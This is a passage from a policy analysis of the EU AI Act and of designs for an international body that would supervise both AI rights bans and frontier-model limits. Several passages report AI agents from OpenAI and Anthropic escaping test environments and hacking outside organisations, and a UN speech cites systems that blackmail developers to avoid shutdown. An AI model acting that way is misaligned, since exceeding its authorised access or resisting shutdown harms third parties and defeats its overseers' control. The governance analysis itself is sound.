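The most serious omission in export tests is the exporters' own conduct. A rule against exporting dangerous chips or models doesn't stop the United States, or any other state with enough chips, from building superintelligence at home. It might even widen such a state's lead over its customers, which would strengthen India's old complaint that exporters write these treaties for their own benefit. An export test could support a catastrophic-risk prohibition by keeping dangerous technology from states outside the treaty, but the states with the largest laboratories would still need to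 accept limits on what they build.

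## The EU AI Act as a working combination

The European Union's AI Act limits what companies and public bodies do with AI inside the EU and leaves exports mostly to other laws, whereas export controls leave a government free to do at home what it won't help others do abroad. The Act bans ten uses of AI and separately regulates the most capable models, so it comes closer than any treaty to combining rights-based use bans with catastrophic-risk prohibitions. It falls short because it doesn't forbid anyone to build or release a dangerous model.

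The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission proposed the Act's one major amendment in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that the amendment added two bans and postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. High-risk systems are those the Act permits with safeguards, such as software that ranks job applicants. The amendment cancelled nothing already in force, so the duties for the most capable models still stand.

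### Ten bans and their exceptions

Article 5 forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system for a banned practice, so it binds developers and users, public and private. The table summarises the text now in force, from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
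|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour | The same |
| Generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people | Allowed with the person's explicit consent |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Allowed where national law gives a defence, as for police investigations |
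| Social scoring | Applies only if people suffer disproportionate treatment, or bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions that rest solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases from the internet or camera footage | Applies only to untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
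| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Doesn't cover labelling of lawful datasets or some police work |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed for three purposes, with prior approval |

A city that refused residents housing because of what they buy and post online would break the social scoring ban, since the data come from an unrelated context. A housing office that scored applicants only on whether they had paid past rent might not break it.

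The Act does not generally ban mass surveillance. Police may use live biometric identification in public to find missing persons or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. National law must permit it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are already looking for. Police therefore could not match every face at a railway station against a national identity register, but they could scan the same crowd for ten kidnapped children. If they recorded the crowd and searched the footage a week later, only the rules for high-risk systems would apply, and the EU has postponed those.

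The bans on intimate images and child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Users break them only by using a system for the forbidden purpose, while developers break them by selling either a system intended for that purpose or a general image generator that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, still allows developers to build the underlying capability. Their safeguards must match the state of the art, and they must show that these prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

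Treaty drafters could use this structure to ban the release of any chatbot that can help people make biological weapons, unless it has effective safeguards. The ban would apply whatever the developer intended. The structure suits superintelligence less well because nobody yet knows what safeguards would be adequate.

So far Article 5 contains only rights-based bans. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), an annual review of the banned practices, describes them as violating fundamental rights by their nature. One member state had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure, which would have come close to a catastrophic-risk prohibition. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger, but promised to monitor it. It had consulted the member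 states in May 2025, more than a year before AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments.

### What developers of powerful models must do

The stricter duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk or change the threshold without a new law.

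The example model from the discussion of definitions, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below the Act's threshold, so its developer would have only basic duties, such as writing technical documentation. A model trained with twice the computation would exceed the threshold, and its developer would have the stricter duties. MIRI's draft treaty would ban both training runs.

Article 55 gives the developers of systemic-risk models four duties, as reproduced by the compliance firms Prighter, in *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, and DATUREX:

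- evaluate the model, including tests in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that these developers must notify the Commission while still developing such a model, and that publishing a model openly doesn't exempt them.

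These duties regulate dangerous models without banning them. A company may train a model that could help someone design a weapon, and may sell it after reducing the risk. Article 93 comes closest to a prohibition, since it allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a particular model. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which largely lets them set their own levels of acceptable risk.

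The Act's rules for AI models also cover rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks, alongside loss of control and chemical or biological incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI agent shutting down a hospital's power could qualify, and so could a face recognition system causing unlawful arrests. One legal definition of an incident can therefore cover both rights violations and catastrophic risks, even if different officials handle the reports.

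### Why two sets of authorities enforce it

| | Banned practices | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who sells or uses the system in the EU, including public bodies | Developers that place such models on the EU market |
| Trigger | A listed practice | The most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Authority | National authorities in most cases; the AI Office in some | The Commission, through its AI Office |
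| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| Duties apply from | 2 February 2025; the two newest bans from 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2025; models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
| Enforcement from | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Under EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned practice, but only up to €300 million for neglecting the risks of a frontier model. Public bodies may pay much less, because each country sets its own limits on fining them.

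Recital 162 in the Act's preamble justifies the Commission's power over models as a way to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Only a few companies build such models, and they sell the same ones in every member state, so it would be wasteful for 27 governments to hire separate teams to test them. Uses of AI are much more numerous and local. An official investigating a housing office needs to know the national housing rules, read the local language and work with the local courts. Governments are also more likely to let their own officials inspect their police than to admit officials from Brussels.

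The division of work isn't perfectly neat. Under the amended text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If a company's chatbot, built on the company's own model, manipulated lonely users into ruinous debts, the AI Office would deal with this as a banned practice. But if a city rented the same model to score its residents, the national authority would deal with the city.

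If that authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days.

### The first investigations of frontier developers

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' cooperation. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine for that alone.

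OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were talking to both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By September, the Commission had asked several unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes these requests as the first reported use of the Commission's new powers.

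News emerged in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

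Bloomberg's sources say formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the research exemption cover the break-outs?

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the companies' testing beyond the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use only for research before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association. The duties in Article 55 may therefore not apply to those models.

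The Commission could answer that Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from a model's development. The duty to notify the Commission during development would also make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be stronger if the agents ran on models already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers only work before release.

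A weaker answer is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which could include what happened at Hugging Face. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory to gather data, and neither company intended its agents to attack anyone. If the Commission fines a company, the company can take these questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

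The research exemption does little to weaken the use bans, because a scoring system still in development has not yet caused anyone to lose a home. It weakens the catastrophic-risk rules more, because a frontier model can attack a stranger's server during a test. The Council of Europe's convention has the same weakness. EU lawmakers gave each set of rules its own trigger and authority but kept one scope clause for both, and that clause may now block their first big case against frontier developers.

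### Little enforcement of the bans so far

The bans have applied since February 2025, but for the first eighteen months authorities could do little to enforce them. In its May 2026 review, the Commission noted that the enforcement rules would apply only from August and that countries were still designating authorities. It found a "lack of practical experience with the prohibitions" and mentioned no fines. National authorities have now had their powers for four months, which is a short time for a first case.

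Regulators have already used older laws to fine companies for similar conduct. In September 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under data protection law for building the kind of face database that Article 5 now bans. Human rights advocates can therefore sometimes get such conduct penalized without the AI Act, although Clearview maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it.

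There are probably many possible cases. The Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents that the OECD's monitor recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. About 20% of them fell under Article 5 or were similar enough to need checking. This share is a rough guide at best, because the monitor relies mostly on news reports and includes incidents outside Europe.

The Commission has used its powers over models faster than national authorities appear to have used theirs over banned practices. One reason is that a single office can write to a handful of companies, while 27 countries must find and investigate thousands of users. The break-outs also gave the AI Office an obvious place to start, so it is too early to say that central enforcement works better.

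### Armies and intelligence services

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public agency or a private contractor. The constitutional basis for this exclusion is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state.

An intelligence agency can therefore run live face recognition across a whole city without breaking Article 5, though human rights law still applies. The Act also does not cover a model that a state laboratory builds only to attack another country's power grid. But if ordinary police use the same face recognition system to look for criminals, its purpose is no longer exclusively security, and the Act covers that use.

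The military exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A company that sells a frontier model in the EU therefore still has duties under Article 55, even if one of its customers is an army.

### The EU's promise under the Council of Europe convention

When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, it declared that, by implementing the AI Act, it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It added that other EU laws may contribute.

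This gives people in the EU more protection than the convention alone, because the Act already bans social scoring by private landlords as well as by cities. The declaration applies only to activities in the EU, so it doesn't cover a European company that sells a scoring system to a government outside the EU.

Relying on the Act to implement the convention also makes the EU dependent on the Act's timetable. Less than two months after the declaration, the EU adopted the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties include much of the risk assessment and documentation that the convention expects, and for most listed uses they now start in December 2027. If the convention entered into force in spring 2027, which is very unlikely, the EU would be bound by it several months before its main implementing law fully applied.

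The declaration does not turn the Act's rules for frontier models into international obligations. The convention contains no compute threshold, so the EU could raise or abolish its own without breaking the convention.

### What a treaty between rivals could copy

EU law has much stronger institutions behind it than any treaty between the United States and China would have. It overrides conflicting national law and applies in every member state without separate ratification. If a government fails to appoint the authorities that the Act requires, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose financial penalties. Under a US-China treaty, either country could refuse to appear before an international court.

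The EU can also change its law over a minority's objections. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members adopted the 2026 amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. National governments vote on such laws by qualified majority, so a government that is outvoted is still bound. The amendment took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, have not produced a treaty in twelve years.

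American developers accept European supervision because they want to sell to the EU's population of about 450 million. This gives the EU some power over companies but much less over their governments. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, as The Next Web reported. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model out of the EU, and the Act wouldn't prevent it from using that model at home.

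The inspection powers would be even harder to reproduce. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), added by the 2026 amendment, lets the AI Office enter the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, copy their records and question their staff. If a company obstructs the visit, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. European governments can accept this because they share courts and don't expect the inspectors to spy for a military rival.

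Agreement was also relatively easy for most EU governments because they had few frontier developers to protect. Governments that did have them were more reluctant. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind general-purpose AI and preferred company codes of conduct. The European Parliament wanted to ban live face recognition in public, with no exceptions for the police. Negotiators settled both disputes in the same final talks that December, agreeing on a limited set of binding rules for models and a face recognition ban with police exceptions. This shows that both subjects can survive negotiation in one package, but not that either side traded one for the other.

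The Act's structure could still work in a treaty. A single treaty could give use bans and frontier rules separate definitions, triggers, penalties and starting dates, as the Act does. It could define shared terms such as "serious incident" once, and set a deadline for answering requests for information across the two parts. The parties could then strengthen one part without reopening the other, as the EU did when it added two bans without changing its rules for frontier models.

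Article 75a also limits the use of what inspectors collect to the purposes of the Act. MIRI's draft lacks such a rule, and a treaty could copy this one almost word for word.

Drafters should not copy the Act's single scope clause, and they would have to write the catastrophic-risk prohibition themselves.

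## Who could supervise a combined regime

The EU already had a commission, regulators and a court to supervise its AI Act. A worldwide treaty would need a *supervisory body*, meaning a committee, court or agency that reviews whether the parties comply. Its drafters could model this body on human rights bodies, which hear from victims and publish criticism, or on technical agencies, which count dangerous materials and inspect the places that hold them.

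### What human rights bodies can do

States that join the main UN human rights treaties must report every few years to a committee of independent experts. For the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, this is the Human Rights Committee, which has 18 part-time members. It compares each government's report with what campaigners say, questions officials in public and publishes recommendations, which the government can ignore.

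A victim can also complain to the committee, but only after trying the courts at home, and only if the state has accepted the complaints procedure. The United States has not accepted it, and China has not ratified the covenant. Complaints often take years, and about 1,800 were waiting before the UN's human rights committees at the end of 2021. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that chronic underfunding and a cash crisis endanger the committees' work (transcript in UNOG Newsroom, *HRC63*, 2026).

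*Special rapporteurs* are unpaid experts whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, appoints to monitor a subject or country. They write to governments and companies, visit countries that invite them, and report to the Council. Several UN experts already work on AI. In June 2026 the rapporteur on free expression, Irene Khan, discussed the effects of AI with governments, according to GICJ, a Geneva campaign group. A year earlier, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) explained how existing principles apply to organisations that buy AI. Budget cuts now affect about one in four of the mandates on particular subjects, according to *HRC63* (2026) by ISHR, an organisation that supports human rights defenders.

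Under the UN Human Rights Council's peer review, every UN member answers questions from other governments roughly every five years. The review works only if the state takes part, and the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) complains of persistent non-cooperation by Nicaragua and the United States.

Courts are the strongest rights bodies because their judgments are binding. Anyone in the 46 Council of Europe states can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights after going through the national courts. About 60,000 applications were pending there at the end of 2024. No international human rights court can give a binding judgment against the United States or China.

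The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on much weaker supervision. Once it is in force, governments will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining. The convention creates no inspectors or complaints procedure. Each party must instead have its own independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and money. That could work for a resident who wants to contest a social score, because a national regulator can question the city, but it would not work for a training limit, since China has no reason to trust an American regulator's assurances about American laboratories.

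### What technical agencies can do

A state without nuclear weapons normally declares all its nuclear material, and the plants that hold it, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then check the declaration against what they can count and measure, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. If they can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's head reports it to a board of 35 states, which can find the state in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council.

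The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, face much lighter inspections than other members because they choose which civilian sites to offer the IAEA. The IAEA is therefore a poor precedent for the hardest part of a frontier AI treaty, in which those two countries would have to open their most valuable laboratories to inspectors.

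The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) applies the same rules to every party. Each year its 193 members declare the chemicals and factories that the convention covers, and inspectors visit some of the declared sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. MIRI's draft treaty reverses this rule by requiring consensus for an inspection to go ahead. The OPCW's rule is better at preventing one powerful state from blocking an inspection of itself, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The organisation can also suspend a member's rights, as it did with Syria's vote in 2021, and refer serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

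| Body | People | Resources and workload |
|---|---|---|
| UN human rights committees | About 170 part-time experts in ten committees | About 1,800 complaints waiting at the end of 2021 |
| European Court of Human Rights | 46 judges | About 60,000 applications pending at the end of 2024 |
| UN human rights office | Lost about 300 posts in 2025 | About $90 million short of its needs in 2025 |
| IAEA | About 2,500 staff | Regular budget above €400 million; about 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year |
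| OPCW | About 500 staff | Budget of about €80 million; about 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic |

The IAEA visits more than 1,300 sites, each two or three times a year on average. That is frequent enough for uranium, which takes time to enrich, but an illegal training run could start and finish between visits.

A referral also has little force against a great power or its allies, because the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto action by the Security Council. And an agency cannot stay in a country whose government no longer consents. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States later joined in, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

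### A rights official takes up catastrophic risk

Türk's speech opening the Human Rights Council's session on 7 September 2026 went well beyond the usual subjects of a rights official. He shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He considered a system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers so that they won't turn it off.

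Türk then asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, and he called for independent verification, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*. He mentioned AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment only afterwards. His criticism of digital surveillance in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia came in a separate passage about repression. He didn't list the red lines he wanted, but the examples he gave alongside his request were of systems that nobody controls.

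A rights institution can reasonably take an interest in catastrophe, since a disaster that kills millions of people violates their right to life. The Human Rights Committee reasoned similarly in 2018, when it declared the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with that right. But having good reason to speak about a danger does not mean an institution is able to supervise it.

Türk's powers come from a 1993 General Assembly resolution. He can monitor human rights, publish reports, and advise and talk to governments, but he can't enter a laboratory, demand a company's records or order anyone to stop a training run. In the speech, he promised to write to AI companies. By contrast, the July break-out by OpenAI's agents led 15 US state attorneys general to demand that the evidence be preserved (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

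In an earlier report, the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended that governments invest in independent risk assessments that involve the people affected, and strengthen cooperation on risks that cross borders, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The office has no authority to carry out such an assessment at a company that refuses.

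Türk has shown some independence from the great powers. He won a second term in July despite opposition from Moscow and Washington, GDN Online reported. But governments can block follow-up on his office's findings. After the office published its assessment of Xinjiang in 2022, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating it.

### What the Human Rights Council did next

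At a session that ended on 7 October, the UN Human Rights Council adopted 37 resolutions, including its first on the specific impact of AI on human rights. Governments had brought competing AI proposals to the session, according to Arete News. *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026) reports that Bangladesh and other countries of the Global South led the AI resolution, in which the Council insists that technical capacities should not be concentrated in a few hands. ISHR welcomed the resolution's attention to economic and social rights and the environment, but regretted that it deals too weakly with AI-enabled surveillance.

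An earlier Council resolution, led by Norway, was firmer, calling on states to forgo biometric mass surveillance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Human Rights Council adopts resolution enhancing protections for human rights defenders*. Like UNESCO's statement, however, it isn't an enforceable ban, because Council resolutions don't bind states.

The Human Rights Council's most useful power for a combined regime is to create investigations. In October 2025 it set up a body to collect and preserve evidence of international crimes in Afghanistan, as UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixtieth Regular Session* (2025) records. It could set up a similar body to investigate a government's surveillance programme. Without that government's consent, the investigators could interview refugees and study leaked files, but they could not enter its data centres.

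They would also need money. In June 2025, Türk's office told the Council that it couldn't deliver some of the work the Council had ordered for 2025 or 2026 (UN Geneva, 2025). Adding frontier AI to its duties without new funds would take staff away from existing rights work and still not pay for a credible inspectorate.

### The bodies that already exist for AI

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Nations General Assembly resolution on Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Neither body can supervise a treaty, and neither can the separate network of national institutes that test advanced models.

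| Body | What it does | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Forty experts assess published research and report each year | Prescribe policy, compel companies to give it evidence, or cover military AI |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies and civil society discuss AI once a year | Adopt binding rules, judge compliance, or cover military AI |
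| Network of national AI institutes | Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises | Order tests, inspect states or block a release |

The panel's job is closer to that of the UN's climate scientists than to an inspectorate's. In September 2026 it issued a warning that drew attention to the July break-out by OpenAI's agents, but it could not have demanded OpenAI's records. It could advise on where to set a treaty threshold. Asking the same scientists to decide whether a state had broken the treaty would be a bad idea, because governments would then have a strong reason to fight over every appointment. The United States already opposed the appointment of the panel's first members.

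The national institutes have more relevant skills. Some of them test models before release, usually by agreement with the developer, and the EU's AI Office can demand access under EU law. Their network, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, gives members no powers over one another. It includes the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China. The new institution that the Call for Control asks governments to explore could fill this gap, but it does not exist yet.

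### A case for testing three designs

Suppose state X has joined both parts of a combined treaty, and the frontier part uses the limits in MIRI's draft. X has permission for a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations on 1,000 chips. An inspector reads the logs and finds that the run has already used 6 × 10²³. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the time left before the run passes the absolute limit of 10²⁴ is

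(10²⁴ − 6 × 10²³) / (4 × 10¹⁷) = 10⁶ seconds,

or less than 12 days.

She also finds that the training data contain face pictures and movement records of 30 million residents, with labels from police cameras. The logs are enough to prove that X has exceeded its permission. The data strongly suggest illegal surveillance but don't prove it, because she doesn't know who collected the records or whether a judge approved their collection. Someone with legal training will have to question the police.

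The two breaches also call for different remedies. The safest response to the training run may be to delete the model and everything used to build it, but a rights investigator needs the records as evidence, at least until the people in them have had a chance to complain.

### One agency for everything

A single agency would have a mandate covering both kinds of prohibition, so an inspector who found a banned training run and banned surveillance cameras at the same company could report both to one director. The director could order the company to stop the run and preserve the records that same day. Smaller states would also have only one organisation to fund and one set of meetings to attend.

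X could offer to stop the training run at once if the agency says nothing about the cameras. A director who fears a catastrophe, and who needs X to admit inspectors again next month, would find this hard to refuse. The victims of the surveillance take no part in the talks, and the danger from the model may be greater. Over several such cases, the agency could start trading away the surveillance ban in return for access.

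A similar conflict helped end the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought promotion had weakened regulation, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs. The comparison is imperfect because a combined AI agency would enforce two sets of prohibitions rather than promote an industry, but its director would still have to choose which set to prioritize.

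Rights complaints could also crowd out work on catastrophic risks. Rights bodies receive thousands of complaints, while a frontier AI agency might receive only a few serious alarms a year. If one office handled both, its managers could spend most of their time on the complaints. Reserving staff for urgent alarms would reduce this problem, but it would be a step towards dividing the agency.

A single agency would probably also get less access. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that X will resist inspections more when inspectors can expose secrets unrelated to the training limit. If every data-centre inspector may also report on the secret police, X's security services will want to keep all of them out. The treaty would then lose inspections of frontier training because it also covers rights.

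### Two chambers with a shared secretariat

Alternatively, one permanent secretariat could serve two chambers that decide separately. The secretariat would receive the inspector's report, then send the chip logs to a technical chamber and a description of the records to a rights chamber. The technical chamber would order X to stop the run, and the rights chamber would open an investigation into the police. X couldn't end that investigation by making concessions about chips, because the technical chamber would have no authority over it.

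The chambers should have different kinds of members. The United States and China are unlikely to let independent experts decide whether they may train a model, so governments would have to sit in the technical chamber, with engineers to advise them. A rights chamber of governments would risk another vote like the one on Xinjiang, so its members should be independent experts with fixed terms, as on the Human Rights Committee. No government should be able to remove a member for an unwelcome finding.

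Each chamber would need only part of the evidence. To open its investigation, the rights chamber needs to know how many people are in the records, which cameras took the pictures, and when. It doesn't need the model, which X will most want to protect from spies. The pictures could stay in X under the secretariat's seal, as nuclear material stays in a country under the IAEA's seal, until both chambers agree to release or delete them.

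The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on hazardous waste and chemicals set a precedent for sharing staff, since they have separate conferences of the parties but a joint secretariat. The UN's human rights committees also share staff, all from the UN human rights office, so the office's cash crisis affects every committee at once. The rights chamber would therefore need its own protected budget and lawyers. Otherwise, the large states that paid for frontier inspections could withhold its funding without voting against it.

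The head of the secretariat would have a lot of power. If that person classified the inspector's description of the records as a military secret, the rights chamber might never learn of the case. The inspector should be able to notify both chambers directly, and the rights chamber should have at least one member with clearance to see what the secretariat withholds.

### Two bodies that must consult each other

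The third possibility is to have a frontier agency and a rights body, each with its own staff and budget and each legally required to inform and consult the other. This suits the framework convention with Protocols A and B described earlier, since some states would join only one protocol.

In the case of state X, the agency must be free to stop the training run first and consult afterwards. A 30-day deadline like the one in the AI Act would be acceptable for an investigation of police cameras, but the training run would pass the limit more than two weeks before the deadline. Before deleting anything, the agency should have to ask whether the rights body needs the records.

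Two separate bodies protect expertise and independence best. The agency can hire people who understand chips, the rights body can hire people who know how to interview victims, and neither depends on the other for money. X may also admit inspectors more readily if their organisation does not judge X's police, although the duty to inform the rights body reduces this advantage.

The duty to consult is the weak point, because an agency that wants to keep its access to X can send a late, vague letter that omits the important parts. The treaty should therefore set a deadline in days and specify what the agency must hand over, such as the number of people in the records and the records' apparent source. It should also let the rights body disclose publicly that a request has gone unanswered.

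The two professions differ on publication. An inspector's quiet agreement with X might stop the training run, but the 30 million residents can't go to court about records they have never heard of. Rights bodies can also be too secretive. ISHR reports that in 2026 the Human Rights Council closed a confidential complaint procedure against Tajikistan without telling the public what it had decided. A combined treaty could let inspectors keep technical details secret but set a deadline for the rights body to publish its findings.

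If X has joined only the frontier protocol, no single agency, rights chamber or separate rights body would have authority over its cameras. The inspector would know of a possibly huge violation and have nobody to report it to. The parent convention should therefore let her agency send a short notice to the UN human rights office, which can raise the matter with any country. X's negotiators would object that this indirectly subjects X to a surveillance ban it never accepted. They would be partly right, but the office could only ask questions and publish the answers.

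Two chambers would handle the original case best, because one office could preserve the evidence while separate decision-makers dealt with the model and the police. But governments would have to agree on a shared secretariat and its budget before chip inspections could begin. Two separate bodies could start at different times, so a frontier agency wouldn't have to wait for the rights body. In that case, governments should write the duty to consult into the agency's founding text, since an agency that had worked alone for ten years would be reluctant to accept it later.
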